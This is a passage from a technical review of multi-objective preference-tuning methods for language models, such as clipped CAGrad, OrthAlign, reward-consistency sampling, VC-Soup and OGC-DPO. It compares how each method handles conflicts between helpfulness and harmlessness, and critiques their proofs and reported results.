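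The clipping test used the quality and conciseness data. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, unclipped CAGrad put a large correction weight on the less important objective, and clipping improved the scores on both objectives. Clipping helped most at extreme weights and less at balanced ones, where it takes effect less often.

RACO's constant c, which loss weighting doesn't have, also needed tuning for each model. Chen and colleagues chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.8 for the base models. Results on Qwen changed little between 0.35 and 0.45, though higher values led to somewhat longer summaries.

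### MGDA-Decoupled

Other researchers have tried to correct MGDA's bias toward short gradients. One remedy, MGDA-Normalised, scales all the gradients to the same length. Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that this treats a nearly finished objective and one that has barely started as equally urgent. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each objective's gradient by its loss, finds the MGDA weights for the results and applies those weights to the original gradients. The ratio of an objective's loss to the length of its gradient roughly estimates how far it still has to go, and objectives with further to go receive more weight.

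On the test problem with the circle, MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA-Normalised and 1,201 for equal loss weighting. Both losses can reach zero on this problem, so it tests speed and involves no lasting trade-off.

Applying the weights to the original gradients does not always give a shared descent direction, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe the method as finding one. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (3, 4) with a loss of 0.5, and the harmlessness gradient is (0.6, −0.8) with a loss of 0.1. Dividing each gradient by its loss gives (6, 8) and (6, −8), so the weights are equal. The average of the original gradients is (1.8, 1.6), and this update raises the harmlessness loss at a rate of 0.2, even though a shared descent direction exists.

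The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback's four objectives with two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion). GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the dataset response that had the highest total score. The net win rate (wins minus losses) rose over the starting model by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen. These were the largest overall gains among the methods compared.

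The advantage over equal loss weighting was much smaller, between 0.3 and 1.4 points on each objective. It appeared on all four objectives with both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that the method gets closer to the Pareto front. But they tested statistical significance only against the starting models, so differences this small could be due to chance. UltraFeedback also has relatively little conflict, and they expect larger gains for objectives that are more strongly opposed. The method doesn't accept preference weights, so users can't choose a particular trade-off.

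### OrthAlign

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train on one objective at a time and try to keep each round from undoing the previous one. After training on harmlessness, they break the change in each weight matrix into directions and rank these by how much they contributed to the change. They then restrict training on helpfulness to directions that contributed little. To choose how many directions to allow, they simulate strong changes along them and take the largest number for which the model's reward on the safety data stays above a threshold.

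The theory makes the strong assumption that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions. If it does, a small update outside them leaves safety unchanged. But the method doesn't ensure this, because it finds its directions from the earlier weight changes, not from the gradient of the safety score. Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the effects of larger updates, but as stated it limits how much the safety score can rise, whereas protecting safety requires a limit on how much it can fall.

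The method nevertheless kept much of the earlier training. The table shows results for a Llama-3 model trained on safety pairs related to BeaverTails and on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on harmlessness only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 38.46% | 77.23% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness first | 88.07% | 71.12% |
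| OrthAlign, helpfulness first | 92.69% | 61.87% |

When harmlessness was trained first, the model lost only about two points of harmlessness and came within about six points of the helpfulness specialist. But each objective did better when it was trained second, so the two rounds of training still interfered with each other. In tests with helpfulness pairs from HelpSteer2, raising the number of available directions from 12 to 26 reduced the share of harmless answers from 93.80% to 81.34%, while the helpfulness win rate barely changed beyond 14 directions.

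These experiments don't include opposite labels on the same pair. The two objectives have separate training data, and the evaluation measures harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary instructions. A model can do well on both by learning which requests to refuse. On the drain pair, by contrast, fully protecting what the model had learned about harmlessness would also keep it from learning the helpfulness label.

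## Keeping only the pairs on which objectives agree

Developers can leave conflicting pairs out of training, since no way of combining gradients can make a single such pair improve both objectives. A reward model for each objective scores both responses in a pair. Subtracting the loser's score from the winner's gives one gap per objective, which is positive if the winner scores higher on that objective. Developers then apply a rule to the gaps to decide whether to keep the pair. In the table of invented scores, the detailed drain answer scored 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and the cautious answer scored 2 and 6. If the detailed answer is the winner, the gaps are +4 and −4, so a strict rule drops the pair.

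Because reward models supply the scores, this also works for pairs that annotators compared on only one objective. The filtering methods differ mainly in how much disagreement they allow.

### Reward consistency

*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict rule. It calls a pair reward-consistent if the winner recorded in the dataset has a higher reward than the loser on every objective. The pair must therefore be an agreeing pair by the reward models' scores, and those scores must also match the dataset's label. In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs failed this test when the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness.

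The researchers justify this using the MODPO gradient, in which the harmlessness gap changes only the strength of the push towards the helpfulness winner. Let G₁ be the gradient without the harmlessness term and ΔG₂ the change the term makes. ΔG₂ points the same way as G₁ if the gap is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. They conclude that G₁·ΔG₂ is at least zero if and only if the pair is reward-consistent.

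They also claim that consistent pairs therefore ensure improvement on all objectives. This doesn't follow, because the result concerns the strength of one push on one pair of texts, whereas improvement depends on what the model writes for other prompts. The equivalence also fails for three objectives, although the proof extends it to them, because the strength of the push then depends on the weighted sum of the two additional gaps. With equal weights, gaps of +3 and −1 strengthen the push even though the objectives conflict.

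The researchers tested the rule on a Llama-3 model. They trained it first for harmlessness on SafeRLHF, a dataset related to BeaverTails, and then for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback. A safety classifier judged its answers to harmful requests, and GPT-4o compared its answers to ordinary instructions with those of the model before any preference training.

| Helpfulness training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
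|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Only consistent pairs | 90.96% | 43.35% |

Keeping only the consistent pairs fully protected harmlessness but lost about four fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Xu, Tong and colleagues suggest that the consistent subset may have been too small. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the inconsistent pairs, also a subset, raised helpfulness more than the full dataset did. The model probably also learned less from the consistent pairs about helpfulness as GPT-4o judged it.

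### Sampling new pairs

To avoid this loss, the researchers build new consistent pairs instead of only deleting old ones. Their method, Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), works as follows for each prompt:

1. Sample eight responses from the fine-tuned model and add the two originals, which makes ten candidates.
2. Score every candidate on every objective.
3. Compare all 45 possible pairs and keep those in which one response scores higher on every objective.
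4. Choose one of the remaining pairs for training. If the model is learning one objective at a time, take the pair with the largest gap on the new objective. If it is learning all of them together, take the pair with the largest weighted gap.

In one example, the prompt is a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry. A detailed "no" with reasons scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, a vaguer answer scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a bare "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. Only the first two answers form a consistent pair, because the first scores higher on both objectives. The bare "no" is the most harmless but the least helpful, so both pairs that include it conflict and are dropped.

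Ten candidates should usually be enough for a few objectives. They form 45 pairs, and if the objectives were unrelated, they would all agree on about 22 pairs on average with two objectives, 11 with three and 6 with four. Closely opposed objectives would agree on fewer. On UltraFeedback, the share of prompts without a consistent pair fell as the researchers increased the number of sampled responses from 2 to 16, and they judged that the method could produce about as much data as the original dataset. Sampling for 10,000 prompts took 15 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 40 minutes for training.

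### Training on one objective after another

In the sequential experiments, the harmlessness-trained model learned helpfulness from one of four versions of the data: the original pairs, the original pairs mixed with the earlier harmlessness pairs, pairs built by RSDPO-W, or pairs built by RCS. Like RCS, RSDPO-W sampled new responses, but it paired the responses with the highest and lowest average rewards, whether or not the objectives agreed.

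| Helpfulness data | UltraFeedback: harmless answers | UltraFeedback: helpfulness win rate | HelpSteer2: harmless answers | HelpSteer2: helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.53% | 72.29% | 71.24% | 60.24% |
| Mixed | 76.53% | 63.72% | 83.26% | 52.09% |
| RSDPO-W | 74.57% | 66.88% | 80.76% | 55.40% |
| RCS | 84.42% | 71.13% | 84.15% | 62.85% |

On UltraFeedback, RCS kept nearly all the helpfulness gain and lost 6 points of harmlessness instead of 34. Harmlessness still fell because the selection favours pairs with a large gap in helpfulness, while the winner may be only slightly more harmless than the loser. OrthAlign started from a model with the same scores and reached the same helpfulness as RCS with about 4 points more harmlessness, so changing the data worked no better here than changing the training method.

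Another comparison on HelpSteer2 isolates the consistency rule by using the same sampling procedure throughout. Choosing the pair with the largest helpfulness gap, without requiring consistency, gave 70.00% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 69.56%. Adding the rule raised harmlessness by about 14 points, to 84.15%, and lowered the win rate by about 7 points, to 62.85%. Choosing randomly among the consistent pairs gave 86.73% and 55.04%. With only one model per variant, these results could all be different trade-offs on a similar Pareto front.

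RCS also has to be applied early. In a third round, the researchers trained for truthfulness. Harmlessness was 86.34% after this round when they used RCS in both the second and third rounds, but only 62.11% when they used the original helpfulness data in the second round and RCS in the third.

### The reported 23.07% gain

The data for simultaneous training combined 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs with 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. ArmoRM scored the sampled responses, and both objectives had equal weight. One baseline, MO-ODPO, samples responses during training and includes the preference weights in the prompt.

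| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original data | 56.15% | 71.05% | 63.60 |
| DPO soups | 60.38% | 67.32% | 63.85 |
| MODPO | 69.42% | 75.03% | 72.23 |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% | 82.03 |
| RSDPO-W | 94.03% | 70.06% | 82.04 |
| RCS | 96.34% | 77.01% | 86.67 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 23.07% in harmlessness and helpfulness. This is the difference between 86.67 and 63.60, so it is in percentage points, and it averages a gain of 40 points in harmlessness and 6 in helpfulness.

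Most of the gain is achieved without the consistency rule. RSDPO-W, which samples responses in the same way and also chooses the largest weighted gap but doesn't check consistency, already gains 18.44 points. The rule adds the remaining 4.63, the average of about 2 points of harmlessness and 7 of helpfulness, so it improved both objectives here, unlike in the sequential comparison. The judges were also different models from ArmoRM, which selected the data, so the gain is less likely to merely reflect ArmoRM's preferences.

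The mixed dataset, however, contains few pairs with opposite labels for the two objectives, because most of its harmlessness and helpfulness labels are on different prompts. A run on SafeRLHF alone tests the problem of conflicting pairs more directly, since each pair has both labels. The rule again helped on both objectives. RCS reached 98.07% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 62.36%, compared with 94.50% and 57.80% for RSDPO-W.

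### Readmitting some inconsistent pairs

Xu, Tong and colleagues also propose two ways to relax the rule. One is to add back some of the original pairs that violate it slightly, meaning those with a reward gap between −1 and 0. In the sequential UltraFeedback experiment, adding 10% of such pairs lowered the share of harmless answers from 84.42% to 82.11% and raised the helpfulness win rate from 71.13% to 73.04%. Adding 20% lowered the harmless share to 75.00% and raised the win rate only to 74.28%.

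The other is to require agreement on only some of the objectives. In the truthfulness round described above, ignoring helpfulness when checking consistency raised harmlessness from 62.11% to 72.30% and lowered the helpfulness win rate from 76.14% to 72.90%. Ignoring harmlessness instead lowered harmlessness to 55.19% and raised the helpfulness win rate to 77.90%. Truthfulness stayed at about 68% in every case. Developers can therefore adjust the trade-off coarsely by choosing which objectives must agree.

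### Scoring consistency by an angle

A graded score makes it possible to adjust the strictness continuously. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, first divide each gap by the spread of that reward model's scores, because reward models use different scales. They then treat the gaps as a vector and measure its angle to the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), which represents equal improvement on every objective. The score is the cosine of that angle:

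consistency = (sum of the gaps) / (√n × length of the gap vector)

Here n is the number of objectives. For gaps of (2, 1), the sum is 3 and the length is √5, so the score is 3/(√2 × √5), or 0.95. For (2, −1), the sum is 1 and the length is the same, so the score is 0.32. The second pair conflicts but still scores above zero, because its gain on one objective is larger than its loss on the other.

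With two objectives, a filter threshold of 0.71 (the cosine of 45 degrees) removes every conflicting pair. A threshold of 0 keeps pairs whose gaps add up to a positive number, including conflicting pairs such as (2, −1). A threshold of −0.71 removes only pairs in which the recorded winner is worse on both objectives.

With three objectives, no threshold on the score exactly separates agreeing pairs from conflicting ones. Gaps of (3, 3, −0.5) score 0.74 although the third objective disagrees, while gaps of (1, 0.1, 0.1) score only 0.69 although all three agree. The score also ignores the overall size of the gaps, so (0.02, 0.01) scores the same as (2, 1), even though gaps that small could easily be reward model error.

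VC-Soup filters each objective's dataset by this score, trains one DPO model per objective on the remaining pairs, and averages the models' parameters as in DPO soups. It then tests the averaged models on a small validation set and discards any that another dominates. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails and on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On both datasets, VC-Soup's Pareto front lay outside those of loss weighting, DPO soups, MODPO and the other baselines.

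The table separates the effect of filtering from that of averaging. The scores are reward model averages on Anthropic-HH, where higher is better.

| Model | Filtered at 0.7 | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Helpfulness specialist | no | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness specialist | no | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Average of the two | no | 1.624 | −0.010 |
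| Helpfulness specialist | yes | 2.095 | 0.116 |
| Harmlessness specialist | yes | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| Average of the two (VC-Soup) | yes | 2.199 | 0.568 |

Filtering accounted for most of the improvement. The filtered helpfulness specialist alone beat the average of the unfiltered models on both objectives. Filtering made each specialist somewhat worse on its own objective, but improved it far more on the other.

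The researchers attribute the better averaging to a smaller distance between the specialists' parameters. They derive an upper limit on the extra loss from averaging two models, show that this limit grows with the square of the distance between them, and find that specialists trained on filtered pairs are closer together. This fits the earlier analysis of DPO soups, in which conflicting pairs drive the specialists apart. But models trained on fewer pairs may also stay closer to their common starting point, so some of the closeness could come from the smaller datasets.

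With honesty as a third objective, VC-Soup had the best average score, 2.387, compared with 1.423 for loss weighting. Most of that lead came from honesty, where the reward model's scores covered a much wider range. Loss weighting was better on harmlessness, scoring 0.455 against VC-Soup's 0.106.

### Selecting pairs by preference divergence

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, rank the pairs and keep a fixed share of them. They want a model that is better overall, so they treat conflicts mainly as faults in the data. Each pair has a label for only one objective, so small reward models trained on the other objectives' labels estimate its gaps on those objectives.

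The rule comes from a training loss for the average of K rewards. Solving for the reward of the labeled objective, as in the derivation of MODPO, gives

Loss = −log σ(K × margin + D)

where D, the preference divergence, is minus the sum of the gaps on all the other objectives. This is MODPO with equal weights, so a pair has more influence on training when D is negative, because the other objectives also favour the winner, and less when D is positive. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this loss costly and sensitive to errors in the estimated gaps, so they use D only to choose the data. They keep the pairs with the most negative values and train on them with ordinary DPO.

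Each estimated gap is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the three other objectives have gaps of 1, 1 and −0.5, D is −1.5, which may be low enough to keep the pair despite the conflict. A theorem shows that this selection minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the loss above. However, the theorem assumes that the margins reached in training stay within the same limits whichever pairs developers choose, and minimising the bounds does not necessarily minimise the loss itself.

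The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The win rate is measured against GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and adjusted for length. The computing time includes the time spent selecting pairs.

| Training data | Share of pairs used | Win rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 21.14% | 33.6 |
| All pairs, relabeled by average rating | 100% | 22.21% | 33.6 |
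| All pairs, with the divergence in the loss | 100% | 24.73% | 42.1 |
| Random selection | 30% | 19.56% | 10.1 |
| Selection with a single overall reward model | 30% | 23.34% | 16.2 |
| Most negative divergence | 30% | 26.11% | 18.6 |

Training on less than a third of the data, selected by divergence, beat training on all pairs. On HelpSteer, training on half the data gave 12.13%, compared with 9.97% for all of it.

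Removing conflicts probably explains only part of this gain. Relabeling every pair by its average rating also resolves the conflicts, but added only about 1 point on UltraFeedback, while selection added 5. A strongly negative divergence requires large gaps on the other objectives, so the rule also favours pairs with a clear difference in quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that ambiguous or overly difficult pairs can harm training even when their labels are consistent.

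The experiments also used versions of UltraFeedback built to contain more conflict. As the conflict level rose from 10% to 30%, the win rate fell from 21.14% to 16.44% after training on all pairs, but only from 26.11% to 24.71% after training on selected pairs. A conflict here means that the label disagrees with the overall preference, so the test measures resistance to misleading labels more than the handling of real trade-offs.

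Training on the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse than before preference training. The same happened with private data from Taobao Live, a live-shopping service. On a scale where the starting model scored 1, training on the half of the data with the highest divergence gave 0.93, compared with 1.53 for the half with the lowest and 1.33 for all the data. In the pairs with the highest divergence, the winner is worse on most other objectives, so training on them for overall quality resembles training on reversed labels. The responses themselves may still be useful, because reversing the label to match the other objectives could give the same pair a strongly negative divergence.

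### What filtering costs

A strict filter would remove more than half the pairs in BeaverTails. Conflicting pairs are most common on prompts like the drain question, where a risky answer competes with an unhelpful one, so the filter disproportionately removes examples of the decisions that are hardest to get right. Filtering also narrows the range of trade-offs, as Li and colleagues found at low conflict rates, and VC-Soup's fronts became shorter as the threshold rose.

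RCS can keep such prompts by finding other responses to them, but its winner only has to beat another candidate, so a poor response can become the preferred one if all the candidates are poor. SIPO is stricter and requires a new response to beat both originals. Xu, Tong and colleagues tried two simple safeguards on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Requiring a minimum gap between the responses raised harmlessness from 80.76% to 82.11% and left helpfulness almost unchanged. Requiring a minimum reward for the winner slightly lowered harmlessness and slightly raised helpfulness.

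Generated responses may also be less varied than the originals. On one measure of textual overlap, where higher means less varied, the original data scored 0.932, RCS 0.949 and RSDPO-W 0.955. RSDPO-W has no consistency rule, so the loss of variety probably comes from generating the responses rather than from filtering them for consistency.

All these methods depend on reward models, whose mistakes can hide conflicts or create them. Suppose that half the pairs truly conflict and that two reward models each judge 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors. About a third of the pairs that pass the filter would still be conflicting, and the filter would remove about a third of the agreeing pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues try to limit the effect of a shared preference for longer answers by training their reward models on a better balance of short and long winning answers and correcting for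 length in the estimated gaps. Data selected without these corrections produced a worse model.

Xu, Tong and colleagues argue that RCS tolerates such errors because it relies mainly on which response scores higher, not on by how much. But its last step chooses the largest gap, which can favour responses that a reward model has overrated. Their tests on HelpSteer2 are still reassuring, because four different sets of reward scores all gave better results than the original data, with 83.07% to 86.65% harmless answers and helpfulness win rates of 61.61% to 63.47%.

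Agreement also becomes rarer with every added objective. If fifteen objectives were unrelated, they would all agree on only one pair in 16,384. Real objectives are usually correlated, but agreement can still be rare. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, tried to apply RCS to fifteen qualities, including accuracy, creativity and candor. They sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts and required the winner to score at least as high as the loser on every quality. Fewer than 2,000 training pairs remained, partly because of other limits on their sampling. They then dropped the filter and paired a large model's answers with a small model's, so their "RCS-adapted" score does not measure how well consistency filtering works.

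Even when a pair is consistent across four objectives, it may carry little information about some of them. When Xu, Tong and colleagues added conciseness to helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, RCS raised the share of harmless answers to 99.23%. But the helpfulness win rate was 64.84%, about the same as with the original data and 10 points lower than RCS achieved with three objectives. Although conciseness was one of the objectives, the answers were also slightly longer on average than the starting model's (1,234 against 1,200).

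Ranking pairs by divergence avoids running out of data, because developers decide in advance how many to keep. With many objectives, however, the sum can hide a few that strongly favour the loser. If a pair has a label for one of fifteen objectives, and ten of the other fourteen favour the winner by 1 while four favour the loser by 1, its divergence is −6. It would rank ahead of a pair on which all fifteen agree but the fourteen estimated gaps are only 0.4 each, because that pair's divergence is −5.6.

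## Evidence that conflicting pairs are worth keeping

Vu and colleagues found that filtering out conflicting pairs can also make a model worse. Their method, OGC-DPO (Objective-conditioned Gradient Coverage DPO), is a form of active preference learning, in which an algorithm chooses which comparisons annotators should label. Labeling a pair under five objectives costs five times as much as labeling it under one, so OGC-DPO chooses an objective along with each pair.

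### One round of OGC-DPO

Each round runs as follows:

1. The current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which form 3,000 pairs. With two objectives, there are 6,000 possible labels to buy.
2. For each objective, a small estimator predicts the probability p that the objective prefers the first response. The estimator is a set of extra weights on a frozen model, trained with DPO on the labels bought so far for that objective.
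3. The algorithm computes q, the probability that the current model assigns to a win for the first response, and takes the gap |q − p|, called the residual.
4. It multiplies the residual by the novelty of the pair's gradient direction for that objective.
5. It picks the label with the highest product, updates its record of the directions covered for that objective, and repeats this until it has chosen 300 labels.
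6. Reward models, standing in for human annotators, provide the labels.
7. The estimators and the model train on the new labels. The model's updates use clipped CAGrad with equal weights.

The estimators know nothing at the start, so the first round buys labels at random.

The DPO gradient (q − t) · h averages to (q − p) · h over the two possible values of the label t, where p is the objective's estimated preference and q is the model's own. A label therefore moves the model on average only if p and q differ.

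Novelty is 1 for a direction that no earlier label for the objective has covered, and it falls slowly as labels repeat that direction. After n labels in exactly the same direction, each with residual r, novelty is 1/√(1 + nr²). With residuals of 0.3, it halves after about 33 labels.

Suppose that in the drain example the detailed answer has an estimated probability of winning of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the model's own preference is 0.5. The residuals are 0.3 and 0.2, so with equal novelty the algorithm would request the helpfulness label first. If earlier helpfulness labels had halved the novelty of this direction, the scores would be 0.15 and 0.2, and the algorithm would request the harmlessness label first.

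### Why the residual cannot vanish

The model has only one preference, q, between the two drain answers, so it cannot match both 0.8 and 0.3. If q is 0.8, the helpfulness residual is zero but the harmlessness residual is 0.5. The larger residual is smallest when q is 0.55, which leaves 0.25 on each. In general, the larger residual is always at least half the distance between the two estimates. Vu and colleagues conclude that filtering removes exactly the pairs on which at least one label is always expected to move the model.

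This is true of the drain pair, but the guarantee depends on how far apart the estimates are, and they do not have to be on opposite sides of 0.5.

| Estimates for the two objectives | Conflicting | Best compromise | Residual left on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.30 | yes | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | yes | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | no | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | no | 0.75 | 0.20 |

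An agreeing pair can therefore keep a larger residual than a conflicting one if the preference is strong on one objective and weak on the other.

### Information or a tug-of-war

A lasting push on the model may not be useful. At the compromise of 0.55, the helpfulness label is expected to push the drain pair one way with a strength of 0.25, and the harmlessness label is expected to push it equally hard the other way. Both labels still look worth buying, but buying both would on average leave the model where it was. Buying only one would pull the model away from the compromise and make the other label look more valuable in the next round. This cycle eventually weakens as novelty falls, but it could use up much of a small budget.

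The score also doesn't distinguish between labels whose pushes add up and labels whose pushes cancel. When q is 0.5, an agreeing pair with estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 has residuals of 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the drain pair. Its two labels push in the same direction with a total strength of 0.5, while the drain pair's labels partly cancel, leaving a net push of 0.1. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores the direction of the push, and that good coverage of gradient directions doesn't guarantee that the model will do well on new prompts.

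Conflicting labels can still restrain the model when other training moves it away from the compromise, as they do in loss weighting. If q were 0.9 on the drain pair, both labels would be expected to lower it, with the harmlessness label having six times the effect.

Vu and colleagues distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones. In one informative example, a user asks how to make a phishing website more sophisticated. One response refuses but offers advice on collecting data legitimately, while the other only refuses. The first scores 16.87 higher for helpfulness and 6.19 lower for harmlessness, so it is much more helpful and only slightly less harmless. In an uninformative example, two bare refusals to a request about emotional manipulation have helpfulness and harmlessness scores that differ by 1.98 and 2.62 in opposite directions, so the model learns little from the pair about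 being both helpful and safe.

The residual barely separates these two cases. The reward models label each pair by random sampling, with the first response winning with probability σ(reward gap). Perfect estimators of these probabilities would give almost 1 and 0 for the phishing pair, and 0.88 and 0.07 for the two refusals. The guaranteed residuals would then be 0.50 for the phishing pair and 0.41 for the refusals, so the uninformative conflict would score nearly as high as the informative one unless its direction was less novel. The labels also don't record that one gap in the phishing pair is much larger than the other.

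### Results against other ways of choosing labels

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF (two objectives), UltraFeedback (four) and HelpSteer (five). Each run used 1,800 labels in six rounds of 300. They compared OGC-DPO with random choice and with two earlier methods, ActiveDPO and APO, which choose pairs and label each one under every objective. The table gives the average reward over all objectives on held-out prompts, multiplied by 100 for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

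| Dataset | Model | Random | Better of ActiveDPO and APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen | 9.37 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 8.27 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gemma | 9.42 | 9.31 | 9.66 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen | 79.69 | 79.80 | 80.01 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama | 78.05 | 78.60 | 78.70 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma | 75.22 | 75.20 | 75.46 |
| HelpSteer | Qwen | 69.46 | 69.45 | 69.55 |
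| HelpSteer | Llama | 69.38 | 69.44 | 69.67 |
| HelpSteer | Gemma | 67.86 | 67.92 | 67.97 |

OGC-DPO had the highest average everywhere, but its only large leads were some of those on PKU-SafeRLHF. It also raised the score on the weaker objective there, reaching 7.66 with Llama, compared with 5.30 for the best alternative. With Qwen, ActiveDPO and APO improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, whereas OGC-DPO improved both. On HelpSteer, OGC-DPO beat random choice by 0.09 to 0.29 points on the hundred-point scale.

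Random selection beat both ActiveDPO and APO on PKU-SafeRLHF with all three models. With random selection, each label covers one objective, and the labels usually fall on different pairs, while ActiveDPO and APO use two labels on every pair they choose. When those two labels conflict, they largely cancel out, which may be one reason ActiveDPO and APO did worse.

The small leads on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer may be due to very noisy labels. ArmoRM labeled both datasets, and its raw scores lie close together. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for inspecting reward models, found average differences of only 0.02 to 0.10 between paired responses. If Vu and colleagues put these raw scores into σ, as their appendix states, the better response would have been labeled as preferred only 50.5% to 52.5% of the time. One of their models answered that a banana is clothing and scored 0.65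 lower for following instructions than a correct answer. With that gap, the wrong answer would still be preferred in about a third of the labels. PKU-SafeRLHF was labeled with the Beaver reward and cost models, whose scores often differ by several points, so it is the only one of the three datasets with mostly reliable labels.

### Leaving out the conflicts

To test whether conflicting pairs helped, Vu and colleagues ran a version of OGC-DPO that skipped them and used the same budget on agreeing pairs. Its average reward was lower than the full method's in all nine settings. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen and Llama, and small elsewhere.

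If skipping conflicts made no difference and the settings were independent, scores would fall in all nine by chance only once in 512 experiments. The settings share prompts, reward models and training code, so they are not fully independent, but the consistent drop makes chance a less likely explanation even where the losses are small. The result also differs from that of Li and colleagues, whose scores fell when conflicting pairs replaced agreeing ones in a dataset of fixed size.

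The experiment doesn't show that the conflict itself helped. OGC-DPO picks the labels with the highest scores, so excluding many of those pairs leaves it with labels that have smaller residuals or less novel directions. Excluding agreeing pairs with equally high scores might have done as much damage.

Without the filter, 50% to 60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO chose on PKU-SafeRLHF were conflicting, as were 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. A pair counted as conflicting if the reward models' scores for at least two objectives favoured different responses. Vu and colleagues attribute these shares to the residual, but they don't give the conflict rate among all available pairs. If each objective independently favoured either response with equal probability, 50% of pairs would conflict with two objectives and almost 94% with five. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports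 that on fresh responses to dialogue prompts, its two reward models' scores conflicted more often than chance. The share on PKU-SafeRLHF could therefore be close to what choosing pairs at random would give.

The same reward models labeled the training pairs and scored the results, so a model could have scored higher by learning their quirks. As a partial check, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of its starting model. OGC-DPO had a higher win rate than the other methods in six of the nine settings, but the check did not include the version without conflicts.

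Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give reasons to want a stronger check in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on the models' own fresh responses, one objective at a time. Their active method chose the prompts the model was least certain about, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It gained almost nothing over random choice and took about 20 times as long per cycle of choosing and training. When a weak reward model supplied the labels, some models beat their starting model in more than 90% of comparisons scored by that reward model, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

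Oh and colleagues also found that results could vary greatly between training runs. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs labeled by a Beaver model, its benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because some runs collapsed. Vu and colleagues repeated only the evaluation, three times per model, so their margins of error don't include variation between training runs. OGC-DPO's larger gains on PKU-SafeRLHF may be real, since it uses a different score from the method Oh and colleagues tested, but confirming them would require repeated training runs.

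### Why filtering can also help

Filtering improved results under different conditions, and several of the differences could explain why conflicts hurt in one case and helped in the other.

OGC-DPO uses fresh responses from the model, so its conflicts are between answers the model actually writes, unlike those in an old dataset, which may be between answers it would never write. The model also writes new responses after each round, and some may do better on both objectives. But fresh responses cannot fully explain why keeping conflicting pairs helps, because Reward Consistency Sampling also used responses from the model being trained, and excluding conflicting pairs there improved both objectives in simultaneous training. However, it sampled responses only once, while OGC-DPO samples again every round.

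OGC-DPO can also collect a single label on a conflicting pair, so the model learns which response is better on one objective without an opposite label on the same texts to cancel it. Filtering helped Zhang and colleagues even though their datasets also had only one label per pair. But they removed labels that conflicted with an overall preference, and OGC-DPO has no such preference.

The training method may also matter. Clipped CAGrad favours updates that improve all objectives, so conflicting pairs may do less damage than they would under ordinary DPO or DPO soups. This could explain why the conflicting pairs did no harm, but not why models trained with them did better, since the models trained without them used the same method.

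The two kinds of study also measure success differently. Vu and colleagues report an average reward at equal weights, which can rise even if one objective falls, while Li and colleagues compare whole Pareto fronts. This probably explains little of the difference in their results. Filtering tends to shorten a front, so comparing whole fronts should make filtering look worse. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a toy example in which models trained only on agreeing pairs miss large parts of the front. Filtering should do best in the middle of the front, but Vu and colleagues found that it did worse there.

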